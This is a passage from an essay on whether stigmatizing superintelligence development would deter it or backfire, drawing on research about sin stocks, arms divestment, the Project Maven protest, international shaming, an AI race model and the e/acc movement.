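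Helms and Patterson (2014) studied this change in *Eliciting Acceptance for Illicit Organizations*, using interviews, press reports and other texts. They argue that the stigma benefited the promoters and could even help them win wider acceptance. Promoters adopted the violent labels that critics had given them, which attracted curious viewers to whom they could then explain the sport. This looks like glamorization.

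The stigma also nearly ruined the UFC. Cable companies stopped showing its fights in the late 1990s, and in 2001 its owners sold it for about $2 million. The new owners sought approval from state athletic commissions and promoted fights with weight classes, gloves and a long list of fouls. They sold the company for about $4 billion in 2016. Notoriety had attracted fans, but the owners made their large profit after the sport had become more respectable.

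It is also unclear whether the fans liked the condemnation. They may simply have liked watching people fight, which was what the critics objected to. Helms and Patterson also studied a sport that had become successful. A study of promoters who went bankrupt under the bans might have found much less benefit from stigma.

### Project Maven and Anduril

The best-known recent attempt by technology workers to stigmatize a line of work was over military AI. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used AI to identify people and objects in drone footage. When Google's staff learned in 2018 that the company was helping, about 4,000 of them signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". Roughly a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

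By Miller's standards, the Google employees' protest against Project Maven was a great success. Only about one in twenty employees signed the letter, and hardly any of them had to leave. But the Pentagon found other contractors, including the data company Palantir, which in 2024 received a contract worth up to $480 million for a later version of Maven. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. The protest kept a very capable company out of Maven for some years and may have slowed the project a little, but it didn't stop it.

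Meanwhile, defence start-ups became fashionable. The most prominent is Anduril, which makes drones, missiles and surveillance systems. One of its founders, Palmer Luckey, had earlier created the Oculus virtual-reality headset. Investors valued Anduril at about $1.9 billion in 2020 and $30.5 billion in June 2025. That year it ran a recruitment campaign with the slogan "Don't Work at Anduril", which sounds like a protest slogan but was meant to convey that the work was demanding and not for everyone.

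There is only a little evidence that the Maven protest backfired by making military work attractive to rebels. In 2019 Peter Thiel, whose venture capital firm had backed Anduril, called Google's behaviour seemingly treasonous because it had refused the Pentagon while doing AI research in China. The protest gave people like him an opponent to define themselves against. But Anduril was founded in 2017, before the protest, so the protest can't have caused its founding.

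Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a more obvious explanation. It showed the public a democracy that badly needed weapons, and it made cheap drones look like the future of war. The war probably explains much of Anduril's growth in 2022, when its valuation rose to about $8.5 billion even as investors cut the value of many other young companies. But the valuation had already more than doubled, to $4.6 billion, between 2020 and June 2021, when money was pouring into start-ups of all kinds.

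Governments also increased military spending, which rose by 9.4% worldwide in 2024 to about $2.7 trillion, the steepest increase since at least the end of the Cold War, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. An engineer who joins a defence company with growing orders may be attracted by its shares. But Forum Ethibel and LuxFLAG (2025), two organizations that certify sustainable investments, say governments often cancel arms orders when a conflict ends. If defence jobs kept their appeal after orders fell, money would be a less convincing explanation for it.

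Defence work became more appealing to engineers as the stigma faded, which is the strongest evidence that the stigma itself didn't attract them. If engineers had wanted to do something their peers condemned, the boom should have come in 2018. It came later, when many of those peers had decided that arming Ukraine was admirable. Layoffs at the big technology companies in 2022 and 2023 must also have made some engineers less choosy.

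The "Don't Work at Anduril" campaign therefore looks more like an imitation of defiance than the real thing. By 2025 an engineer could join Anduril and expect many of his peers at other companies to be impressed. The campaign's designers evidently thought some good candidates would respond to a hint of the forbidden, and they may have been right. But we can't tell from applications after a publicity campaign which part of it worked. To find out, Anduril would have had to run an ordinary advertisement in similar places and compare the results, and it hasn't published such a comparison.

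### What happens when investors refuse to buy

Investors can shun a company by refusing to buy its shares or by selling those they own. Each seller needs a buyer, so the sale itself doesn't take money from the company. But if many people want to sell, the price has to fall until others are willing to buy. Those buyers pay less for the same future profits, so their expected return is higher.

Suppose a gambling company will pay a dividend of $8 a share next year, the dividend will grow by 4% a year, and investors want a 12% return. A standard formula divides the dividend by the difference between the two rates, so the share is worth $8 ÷ (0.12 − 0.04), or $100. If investors who shun the company push the price down to $83, the same dividends give a buyer a return of about 13.6%.

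That extra 1.6 percentage points is also a cost to the company. To raise a billion dollars, it must now sell about 12 million shares instead of 10 million. An expansion that would earn 13% was worth doing when investors wanted 12%, but it no longer is. However, a company that funds its growth entirely from profits can get by with a low share price for a long time.

*The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) looked for this pattern in American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. It compared these "sin stocks" with shares in similar industries, such as food, soft drinks, hotels and entertainment. Institutions owned about 23% of the typical sin company and 28% of a comparable one. Pension funds, universities, banks and insurers accounted for most of the difference. Mutual funds and hedge funds, which face less public scrutiny or care more about finding underpriced shares, didn't own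 significantly less of the sin companies.

The sin companies' shares were about 15 to 20% cheaper relative to measures such as profits and assets, and from 1965 to 2006 they returned roughly 3% a year more than comparable shares. Excluding tobacco companies, whose owners may have been lucky in the courts, the figure was 2.5%. An extra 2.5% a year for 40 years would have left an investor who ignored the stigma with about 2.7 times as much money as one who respected it. Hong and Kacperczyk found a similar premium in Canada and Europe. They also found that sin companies borrowed more, as one would expect if selling shares was expensive for them.

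Investors who hold a company's shares while it is becoming disreputable do much worse than those who own them afterwards. Hong and Kacperczyk estimate that tobacco shares lagged the market by about 3% a year between 1947 and 1965, or roughly 40% in total, as the evidence on cancer accumulated. The high returns went to people who owned the shares after the price had adjusted. An early investor in AI who expects a stigma to grow therefore has reason to worry, even if a later investor would profit from it.

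### Challenges to the sin premium

The sin premium may have little to do with stigma. Blitz and Fabozzi argued in 2017 that it disappears once researchers adjust for strong profits and cautious investment, which go with high returns in any industry. Tobacco companies have both, so on this view they did well for the same reasons as any profitable company that invests cautiously. The criticism is serious, but it could go too far. If stigma makes it expensive for a company to raise money, the company will also invest cautiously, so adjusting for investment might remove part of the effect that Hong and Kacperczyk were trying to measure.

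There are other reasons for doubt. Hong and Kacperczyk's main comparison gave every company equal weight, so a small casino operator counted as much as Philip Morris. In 2006 their list had only 56 companies, more than half of them in gambling. Some of the extra return may also compensate investors for the risk of lawsuits. They acknowledge this, but argue that social disapproval makes lawsuits more likely. Their results stayed much the same when they added defence companies, which many Americans don't consider sinful. That might mean defence carries a stigma too, or that something other than stigma explains the returns.

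Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, challenge more broadly the idea that selling shares hurts companies. They calculate how much the cost of capital (the return a company must offer investors) rises when socially conscious investors sell. The increase depends on how much of the market those investors own, how many companies they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest. In the United States, they estimate, such investors hold under 2% of stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. The avoided shares move so closely with the others that ordinary investors will readily swap one for the other.

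On these figures, divestment raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A company that raised a billion dollars would have to earn an extra $44,000 a year, a negligible amount for a company that size. Berk and van Binsbergen also found that share prices hardly moved when companies entered or left the index followed by the world's largest social index fund.

A textbook model gives almost the same answer and shows how it changes as more investors shun the shares. The extra return is about *P* × *q* × (1 − *ρ*²) × *s*/(1 − *s*), where *P* is the normal reward for holding shares, *q* the shunned part of the market, *ρ* the correlation between the shunned shares and the rest, and *s* the proportion of money held by investors who shun them. If *P* is 6%, *q* is a quarter and *ρ* is 0.93, the extra return is about 0.004 percentage points when *s* is 2% and still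 only 0.2 points when *s* is 50%. It reaches 0.8 points at 80% and nearly 4 at 95%.

This fits Berk and van Binsbergen's conclusion that socially responsible investors would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. It also lends some support to Zoltu's view that a stigma must be nearly universal to matter. A modest stigma on AI shares would barely affect their price, but a near-universal taboo could make capital very expensive.

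Hong and Kacperczyk's premium is hundreds of times larger than 0.44 basis points, and the two results are hard to reconcile. Hong and Kacperczyk's explanation requires willing buyers to be scarce or cautious, for instance because fund managers charge fees and private investors don't like to hold too much of one risky industry. Berk and van Binsbergen's assumes that there are plenty of willing buyers. Evidence from South Africa under apartheid favours the second view. A 1999 study by Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, which Hong and Kacperczyk themselves cite, found that the shareholder boycott had little discernible effect on the companies involved.

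Both theories are about shares that already exist, while frontier developers need investors to provide new money. Berk and van Binsbergen think that refusing new money to a profitable project is also futile, because somebody else will provide it, and that investors who want to change a company would do better to keep their shares and vote. The claim that somebody else will provide the money is convincing for a brewery but less so for a project that needs tens of billions of dollars, since few investors can supply that much and each refusal leaves a bigger gap. However, more investors will be willing to fund a developer that looks likely to earn enormous profits.

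### Arms makers that sold up

A company can also respond to a stigma by getting out of the business. Durand and Vergne (2015), in *Asset divestment as a response to media attacks in stigmatized industries*, studied arms makers that the press had attacked. A company was more likely to sell off some of its arms business if it or its competitors had been attacked. Durand and Vergne explain that companies in a tainted industry don't like to draw attention to being in it, so they would rather leave quietly than defend themselves in public.

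This is good evidence for Miller's prediction that parent companies would sell or close their AI divisions. It also suggests that critics needn't attack every company, because other companies notice when one is attacked. But the evidence applies best to companies with other products. An aircraft manufacturer can give up a missile factory and keep making airliners. By the same reasoning, Google or Microsoft could give up superintelligence much more easily than a company that does little besides AI.

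When an owner sells an arms factory, however, it goes to a buyer who minds the stigma less and will presumably care less about the next critical article. Total arms production falls only if the new owner is poorer or less competent. That might well be the case for AI, because a division that left Google would lose easy access to Google's computers and cash.

Shareholders may also resist. Someone who owns stakes in several arms makers has a reason to stop any one of them from giving in to critics, since a concession by one puts pressure on the rest. There is some evidence that such investors buy into arms makers under attack in the press, and that those companies then concede less. This is a backlash, but its motive is to protect an investment, and it doesn't depend on press criticism making weapons more glamorous to anyone.

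### Deterrence, compensation and attraction

Deterrence was clearest in the first Zurich experiment, where the dishonest job put off so many people that less of the work got done. Google's withdrawal from Maven and the sales by arms makers also show that stigma can change what a company does. But in both cases other companies could carry on with the work, so stigma affected the total amount of work less than it affected the company that left.

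If the wage premium and the sin-stock premium are both real, they are evidence that stigma keeps some workers and investors away, because otherwise nobody would have to pay the rest extra. They also show that money can attract enough people to keep an industry going. How much the stigma reduces the work depends on the budget. A company with a fixed payroll that has to pay 15% more per person can hire about 13% fewer people. A company with eager investors can pay the premium and hire as many as before, in which case the stigma mainly transfers money to the workers who care least about it.

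Attraction to the stigma itself has much weaker support. Mixed martial arts is the best example, but its fans may have come for the fighting. The dirty-work theory explains why people stay in jobs that others condemn, not why they take them, and Anduril advertised its defiance after most of the risk to an engineer's reputation had passed. The strongest evidence would be people accepting lower pay because others condemn the job, but on average even the least scrupulous students in Zurich didn't do that.

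## How governments respond to foreign condemnation

Shaming engineers and investors in one country would do little to restrain a state programme in another, so a worldwide taboo on superintelligence would need governments to accept one another's judgment. Political scientists have studied whether they do, mostly in disputes over human rights and more recently over climate change.

### Germany, Austria and Cuba

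*Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen, 2014) describes three ways a government can respond to stigma. It can admit it did wrong and try to become respectable again, as West Germany did after the Second World War. It can accept the standard but deny having broken it, as Austria did in 2000. Or it can reject the standard and take pride in the condemnation, as Cuba did.

The Allies who occupied Germany in 1945 at first forbade their soldiers to speak even to German children. West German leaders sought acceptance by joining Western institutions, including NATO in 1955, and from the 1980s the country built Holocaust memorials and Jewish museums. In 2007 Poland's prime minister claimed extra votes in the European Union because the Nazis had killed so many Poles. By then the stigma had changed so much that other members called Poland backward.

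East Germany had the same past, but its government depicted East Germans as heroic resisters of Nazism and put all the blame on the West. The contrast with West Germany suggests that a government's response depends less on what its country did than on whose approval it wants. West Germany was also defeated, occupied and in need of allies, and neither the United States nor China is likely to be in that position.

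In February 2000, the other 14 EU members froze bilateral relations with Austria because Jörg Haider's far-right Freedom Party had joined its government. Some leaders refused to be photographed with the Austrian chancellor, Wolfgang Schüssel. He insisted that Austria shared Europe's democratic values, and threatened to veto the admission of new members. The 14 lifted the sanctions after seven months. Three experts they had appointed concluded that the sanctions had offended Austrian voters and strengthened the Freedom Party.

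The sanctions failed to remove the Freedom Party from office, but it is hard to show that they helped it in the long run. Its share of the vote fell from 27% in 1999 to 10% in 2002. Adler-Nissen suggests that the condemnation may have entrenched the far right, because two far-right parties won about a third of the seats in parliament in 2008, but that election came eight years after the condemnation.

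The United States tried to stigmatize Cuba but ended up isolated itself. It began a total trade embargo in 1962, and in 1996 it strengthened the penalties for foreign companies that traded with Cuba. Canada, Mexico and the EU responded by making it illegal for their citizens to comply. Cuba's leaders presented themselves as defenders of poor countries against a bully. In 2004 American diplomats in Havana put up Christmas lights with the number 75, for 75 dissidents Cuba had detained, and the Cuban authorities responded with billboards of American soldiers torturing Iraqi prisoners. In 2009 the United Nations General Assembly condemned the embargo by 187 votes to 3.

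Many of those 187 governments probably objected to being told whom they could trade with and did not particularly admire Cuba. Cuba's defiance was also expensive, and the country relied on Soviet subsidies and later on Venezuelan oil. Adler-Nissen acknowledges that a government can win ideological victories through defiance while its people suffer.

Adler-Nissen thinks two things largely determine how a government responds. It is more likely to accept a stigma if it shares the norm it is accused of breaking and respects the moral authority of its critics. It is less likely to do so if it is powerful, because powerful states may feel they can ignore criticism. This is a problem for a taboo on superintelligence, because the states best able to build it are also among the hardest to shame. However, she chose her three countries because they roughly fitted her categories, so her cases aren't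 evidence of how common each response is.

A government accused of building superintelligence would probably try Austria's answer first. It could agree that nobody should build an uncontrollable machine and say that its own system was under control, or wasn't superintelligence at all. In survey experiments, Americans became less willing to punish a foreign government for military aggression or human rights abuses if it denied the charge or claimed that the rule didn't apply. A rebuttal from an international organization cancelled the effect of a denial but was less effective against the claim that the rule didn't apply. Campaigners will probably hear that claim often, because they haven't agreed on what superintelligence is.

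### Why leaders gain by defying critics

A leader who resists foreign pressure can look like the defender of the nation, while one who gives in looks weak. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Terman makes this central to her explanation of why condemnation backfires. Earlier, while working for a human rights organization focused on women in Muslim-majority countries, she found that shaming was often counterproductive. She told UChicago News that international shaming increases both nationalism and hostility to human rights advocacy.

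In an earlier interview, CISAC's *State shaming often ineffective*, her main example is Uganda. A 2009 bill proposed harsh punishments for homosexuality, including death in some versions. Western governments condemned it and suspended aid. Many Ugandans then came to see the bill as a symbol of independence, and parliament passed it unanimously. President Yoweri Museveni, who by all accounts had wanted something milder, signed it in front of the international press. The constitutional court later struck the law down because too few members had been present for the vote, which let Museveni get rid of it without seeming to obey foreigners.

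Ugandan politicians might have passed the bill anyway, since hostility to homosexuality was already widespread. Museveni's reluctance is the best evidence that foreign pressure made a difference, because he had a reason to stop the bill but found that harder once foreigners demanded it. Terman also thinks that defiance continues after the dispute ends, because it makes the condemned practice part of a nation's identity. Uganda did pass another harsh law in 2023, with the death penalty for some offences.

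In Terman's theory, unlike Brehm's, a leader can defy a foreign demand without feeling any reactance himself. He may not care about the forbidden thing at all, as long as his voters resent being told what to do. Terman therefore suspects that democracies may be more prone to defiance than dictatorships, because their leaders depend more on public approval. If so, a Chinese demand for restraint might be harder for an American president to accept than an American demand would be for a Chinese leader.

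A government's response also depends on who criticizes it. Criticism from an ally puts a valuable relationship at risk, and it is more believable because the ally has reasons to keep quiet. Criticism from a rival puts less at risk and looks like an attempt to gain political advantage. Terman concludes that shaming is most likely to work when the critic is a strong ally and the target already accepts the norm.

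Unfortunately, governments generally criticize rivals more often and more harshly than friends because they have less to lose and more to gain, according to an essay in Public Seminar. The United States, for example, was reluctant to shame Saudi Arabia over the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, and China's partners have refused to condemn its treatment of the Uyghurs. This habit biases the historical evidence. If rivals do most of the shaming, many of its failures may be due to who was speaking, and the record will understate how useful condemnation by allies is.

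### Humiliation and national status

Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, emphasizes the emotions of the people being criticized. He distinguishes guilt, which concerns a bad action, from shame, which implies a defect in the person or group. A country can stop an action more easily than it can change what it is. If people take criticism as contempt for their culture, they may fear for their group's independence and safety. Religious and political leaders can then recruit them into a movement that takes pride in the condemned practice, and the movement may survive long after the criticism ends.

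In March 2019, Snyder examined the ten latest reports from Human Rights Watch. He judged that six to eight of them went beyond criticizing a government to shaming it. In all ten, the abuses reflected attitudes that many ordinary people held, such as prejudice against women or opposition to immigration. Readers who shared those attitudes could feel that a report was about them, even though Human Rights Watch had aimed it at officials.

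Superintelligence is different because no nation has a tradition of building it. In the poll published with the Statement on Superintelligence, most Americans didn't want anyone to build it under present conditions. A foreign critic could therefore condemn an American company without insulting many American voters, as long as he didn't seem to be criticizing America itself.

That may be harder with a country that sees technology as a way to recover lost status. Snyder cites research on Chinese resentment of past humiliations, including the nineteenth-century Opium Wars and the Japanese occupation. A Western demand that China give up the most powerful technology in the world might sound to many Chinese people like another attempt to keep the country weak, especially if Western companies were still ahead.

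But Snyder also gives a Chinese example of successful shaming. Nationalists helped end foot-binding by arguing that it made China look backward to the rest of the world. These critics were insiders who wanted their country to be respected. The same desire for status would favour building superintelligence as long as people associate advanced AI with modernity. Chinese campaigners against superintelligence would have to persuade their compatriots that a serious country doesn't build machines it can't control.

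Snyder's other conditions are similar to the advice that some of Miller's critics gave him. Shaming works better when it is respectful, targets particular behaviour, and allows the person or group to be welcomed back afterwards. Calling a country's engineers traitors to humanity is disrespectful and may also fail the other two conditions.

### Experiments on foreign criticism

Survey experiments can test whether condemnation changes what voters want. Political scientists have found effects in both directions.

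For *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz asked 2,884 Americans in 2018 to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement on climate change and promised to cut carbon emissions by 25%. Some read that the government then did nothing, some that it cut emissions by 5%, and some that it kept its promise. Half of each group also read that many countries had said the United States "should be ashamed of itself".

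Shaming reduced approval mainly when the government had done only part of what it promised. When it made a 5% cut instead of the promised 25%, shaming lowered approval from 64% to 42%. Approval hardly changed when the government did nothing (17% without shaming and 16% with it) or kept its promise in full (73% and 70%). Tingley and Tomz suggest that criticism is most persuasive when people have mixed feelings about a policy. If foreigners criticized the government only when it fell short, moving from a 5% cut to the full 25% would raise its approval by about 30 points, compared with 9 points if nobody criticized it.

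Shaming caused no general backlash, even among Republicans, whose approval of the 5% cut fell by 15 points, compared with 24 among Democrats. In a follow-up with 1,214 people, the government replied that other countries had no right to meddle and were trying to hurt or control the United States. This defiance reduced the loss of approval only from 22 points to 16. In another group of 1,160, where the government apologized and promised to do more, the loss was only 8 points. If these results are typical, a president gains less from defying foreign critics than Terman's theory implies.

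Who the critics were also made little difference. In a fourth experiment, with 2,878 people in January 2021, criticism reduced approval by between 13 and 19 points whether it came from allies, other countries or both. Terman's distinction may apply more to human rights than to climate change. But "countries that were not US allies" is a vague description, and respondents might have reacted differently if Tingley and Tomz had named China.

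In all of these experiments, the imaginary government had made a public promise and could be accused of breaking it. No government has made a comparable promise about superintelligence. The participants were also judging a short story, without weeks of angry television coverage or politicians competing to sound patriotic. A 22-point effect on approval is large, but it might shrink if people heard both sides for months.

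Evidence from China, by contrast, suggests that foreign pressure can improve citizens' views of their government. Gruffydd-Jones, a political scientist at the University of Kent, argues that citizens who hear about such pressure think more about defending their country and less about individual abuses. His survey experiment found that pressure over women's rights made Chinese citizens more satisfied with their government's behaviour. The effect also appeared outside the experiment. In the five days after President Obama met the Dalai Lama in 2011, Chinese people were more likely to say their country was democratic. Among those of above-average patriotism, the increase was over 11 percentage points.

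Obama's meeting with the Dalai Lama didn't make China any more democratic, so the change must have come from how people felt about the criticism. Terman would expect a backlash in such a case, because a rival was interfering in a matter that involved China's territory. But Gruffydd-Jones notes that in some other experiments, hearing about foreign criticism made people more likely to disapprove of their own government and call for reform.

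Authoritarian governments can also choose which criticism their citizens hear, publicizing foreign condemnation that they expect to rally people behind them and suppressing the rest. But publicizing criticism, even of other countries, can have side effects. *Call Me By Your Name* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2025) argues that when the Chinese Communist Party publicizes American racial discrimination, it may draw attention to human rights norms that it normally censors. Chinese reports about reckless American AI companies could similarly lead people to worry about reckless AI companies in general, though nobody seems to have tested this.

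People who negotiate climate agreements are fairly optimistic about shaming. In a survey of more than 800 diplomats and scientific experts, 77% supported comparing countries' efforts as a way to shame governments, and 57% expected it to have a substantial effect, according to UC San Diego Today. They know how governments behave in negotiations, but they have also spent years on agreements enforced mainly by shaming, so they may not want to believe it is useless.

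Praise might be safer than condemnation. In another survey experiment, people became more supportive of joining a hypothetical treaty against explosive weapons if they heard that other countries would praise their government for it. Shaming had no such effect. For superintelligence, the equivalent would be to honour the first government to stop developing it, which would give its leader something to boast about at home.

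### Resentment or rivalry

A government may refuse to stop building superintelligence because it resents being judged or because it fears that a rival will build it first. In the second case, the tone of the request hardly matters. Only resentment is a backlash against stigma, though either motive can lead officials to make the same defiant speech.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of rivalry that leaves out resentment. Each of two states chooses whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but brings a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both states. The best choice depends on which state is ahead and by how much, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a catastrophe would be.

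The model has four possible results. Both states pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they are more afraid of losing. Between these extremes, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the state that is behind risks trying to overtake it.

A simplified calculation shows how resentment of foreign criticism could affect a state's choice between racing and pausing. Suppose that winning safely is worth 1 to the state, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe does harm *C*. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and if none occurs, the state has a 60% chance of winning. Pausing gives it a 40% chance of winning, and the rival creates no risk of its own. Racing is then worth 0.85 × 0.6 − 0.15*C*, or 0.51 − 0.15*C*, and pausing is worth 0.4, so the state should pause if *C* is above about 0.73. If its leader would also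 gain 0.05 in popularity by defying foreign critics, *C* would have to be above about 1.07. If the critics could instead reduce the value of racing by 0.05 through lost trade and prestige, the state should pause if *C* is above 0.40.

Condemnation can therefore move the threshold either way, but a state would pause, however harsh its critics were, if it thought superintelligence would probably destroy it. A campaign that convinced officials of the danger might be more effective than one that shamed them. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising, though much of their evidence is about scientists and the public, whose fears governments don't necessarily share. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which organized the Statement on Superintelligence.

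As an example of the opposing view, Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which warned that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Wu presented the roadmap in September 2025, about a month before the Statement came out, so it is evidence of competition and can't have been a response to the Statement. Roussel and colleagues mistakenly say that he announced it shortly after the Statement, which could make it look like defiance.

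Chinese officials have generally preferred Austria's approach to Cuba's when discussing AI risks. In February 2025 China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. That July, Premier Li Qiang called for a balance between development and security and proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI. None of this commits China to stopping anything, and supporting safety in general is easy. But when a government publicly accepts the need for control, its critics can at least hold it to that position. China complains more heatedly about American restrictions on chip exports, because they come from a rival and directly limit what China can build.

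The Trump administration has rejected a slowdown, but it also talks about beating China, so its position is hard to attribute to hurt pride alone. A better test would be to ask American and Chinese citizens whether they support a pause, while varying whether the request comes with foreign condemnation of their country and whether the other country has verifiably agreed to pause too. If support fell only when the request came with condemnation, campaigners should change their language. If support rose mainly when the rival had also agreed to pause, they would do better to work on inspections.

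## Accelerationism as an identity set against AI safety

Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, put the label in their online names and define themselves against people who want to slow AI down. A Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos launched the movement in May 2022 with an announcement he later admitted was partly a "shitpost", as Nadia Asparouhova recounts in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In December 2023, Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and quantum computing engineer.

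### A joke about effective altruism

The name parodies effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Many of them consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. In a public audio chat in March 2023, Verdon and another pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, told the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen how e/acc began. According to an unofficial transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon said they had started by "ripping on EAs and AI safety" and had "bonded over that". Bayeslord recalled talking at three or four in the morning with perhaps 5 to 20 people.

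The founders were therefore hostile to the AI safety community from the beginning, but they had other grievances too. Verdon called e/acc a revolt by talented engineers against the bureaucracy of big technology companies, and he wanted to cheer up friends who were miserable because of predictions of doom. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* had alarmed bayeslord, who read it as recommending a world government with universal surveillance. Bostrom did argue that surviving some future technologies might require something like this, but he was more hesitant than bayeslord suggested.

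Hardly anyone was trying to disgrace AI engineers in 2022. Many effective altruists worked for AI companies, and Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. But Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that he saw e/acc as a response to effective altruists' "moral judgemental-ness". He thought it comforted highly paid researchers by casting them as heroes in a cosmic story. If he is right, disapproval provoked a reaction before it became a campaign, though the reaction mainly helped people feel better about jobs they already had, as the theory of dirty work would predict. Hendrycks is a critic guessing at his opponents' motives, but the account given by e/acc's founders partly supports him.

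### The will of the universe

Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, base their case for accelerationism on the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter tends to rearrange itself in ways that capture energy from its surroundings and disperse it. They infer that the universe strongly favours futures in which matter captures and disperses more energy. In their view, life spreads because copies of an organism consume more energy than one organism does, and intelligence helps life find more energy to consume. They also regard companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it directs resources to the useful ones. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up these processes.

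England's theory is contested, but even if the physics is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a process can be natural and still be bad. One reader replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her body should fertilize the soil. It is also unclear why a process that physics makes so likely would need people to promote it.

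The founders' argument against regulation is better. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. If two populations have the same average fitness, one with four times the variance of the other will improve about four times as fast. By analogy, a hundred companies trying different things should find a good use for AI sooner than a hundred companies following one government plan.

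Selection works because failures disappear and successes survive, so the analogy with evolution assumes that no single failure will destroy the successes too. That is reasonable for restaurants, since a bad one can close without harming the others. But people who fear superintelligence think that a single failure could kill everyone, in which case more variety would mean more chances of a fatal mistake.

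Jezos and bayeslord credit the British philosopher Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Land depicted it as an alien force that uses people for its own ends and may eventually have no place for them. In the March 2023 conversation, the founders and their guests kept the idea but treated this intelligence as benevolent. Andreessen said of capitalism, "It's actually good." Verdon, speaking as Beff, was less reassuring about humans. He considered himself a "post-humanist" and thought that intelligence would have to leave biological bodies to reach the stars.

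Some older accelerationists found e/acc rather tame. Xenogothic (2023), in *Effective Accelerationism*, called it "a centrist accelerationism" and was amused when Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, more or less agreed. Tan described himself as a moderate Democrat and e/acc as nonpartisan. The movement included both Tan and Verdon, so its members clearly didn't have to agree about whether machines should replace people.

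### The cost of delay and the danger of control

The simplest argument for acceleration is that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and many other causes, so delaying it means more people die. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) makes this argument and calls deaths that AI would have prevented, had it been developed, "a form of murder".

Calling a ban on advanced AI "murder" is excessive, but people would die because of the delay. If advanced AI would save 5 million lives a year, a ban that delayed it by ten years would lead to 50 million deaths. But if the ban also made a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people less likely, a reduction of about 0.6 percentage points would be enough to save as many lives, on average, as the delay lost. The ban therefore makes sense to someone who thinks it would remove even a 2% chance of extinction, but not to someone who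 thinks the danger is imaginary. Pointing out that delay leads to deaths won't settle the disagreement, because campaigners for the ban can accept that and still think it would save more lives.

The argument also supports AI in general more than it supports superintelligence. A program can design drugs or drive cars without outdoing people at everything else, and Miller exempts narrow tools from his stigma. But the line between narrow tools and superintelligence may be hard to draw in law. The pause in the House bill would cover any system trained with enough computing power, whatever its purpose.

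The argument about power can apply even if AI is very dangerous. Bayeslord worried that if only a few organizations had access to powerful models, everyone else would be defenceless against whoever misused one. On this view, spreading the models widely would let society adapt gradually. Andreessen compared the experts who want to supervise AI to priests and communist intellectuals, who also thought they knew what was best for everyone else and ended up with power over them.

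Safety rules can protect large companies, which can afford lawyers and inspectors more easily than start-ups can. But AI can concentrate power even without regulation. Bayeslord conceded that if bigger models kept getting better, control would become more centralized over the next few years. Training a frontier model already costs far more than most companies have. A ban on superintelligence would also bind the largest developers, unlike a licence that only they could afford. The remaining worry is that the state would have to monitor computing closely enough to enforce the ban.

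### Doomers, decels and other enemies

E/acc supporters call people who fear extinction from AI "doomers" and people who want to slow technology down "decels". Asparouhova observes that e/acc may not be sure what it is for, but "it does know what it's against". Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates and had hoped to find allies in e/acc, told Dodds that he found no conferences, meetings or foundations. Dodds describes the movement as a cloud of memes and blog posts. With so little organization, supporters stayed together largely because they had a shared enemy.

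In a section of his manifesto called "The Enemy", Andreessen says that society has suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" for six decades, under names including "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". His other enemies include stagnation, bureaucracy, socialism, monopolies, central planning and the precautionary principle, the idea that a technology should be held back until there is good reason to think it is safe. He says the enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas", and then describes those who hold the ideas as suffering from resentment, bitterness and rage. His closing list of "patron saints" begins with the Twitter accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord.

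AI safety is a small part of Andreessen's list of enemies. Most entries are much older complaints about environmentalists, regulators and universities, and he would still have had many enemies to list if nobody had worried about superintelligence.

In November 2023 hundreds of people went to an e/acc club night in San Francisco, where they danced under banners reading "ACCELERATE OR DIE" and "COME AND TAKE IT". The musician Grimes performed, although she said she deeply disagreed with the movement and considered it "enemy territory". The party glamorized defiance in a sense, but it isn't evidence that anyone took up AI research as a result.

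The two sides also partly agreed. Verdon and bayeslord repeatedly said they supported work on alignment, which bayeslord called "reliability engineering". He still wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". If the founders objected mostly to the people calling for safety, campaigners might have done better to have others make the case.

### The pause letter and Altman's dismissal

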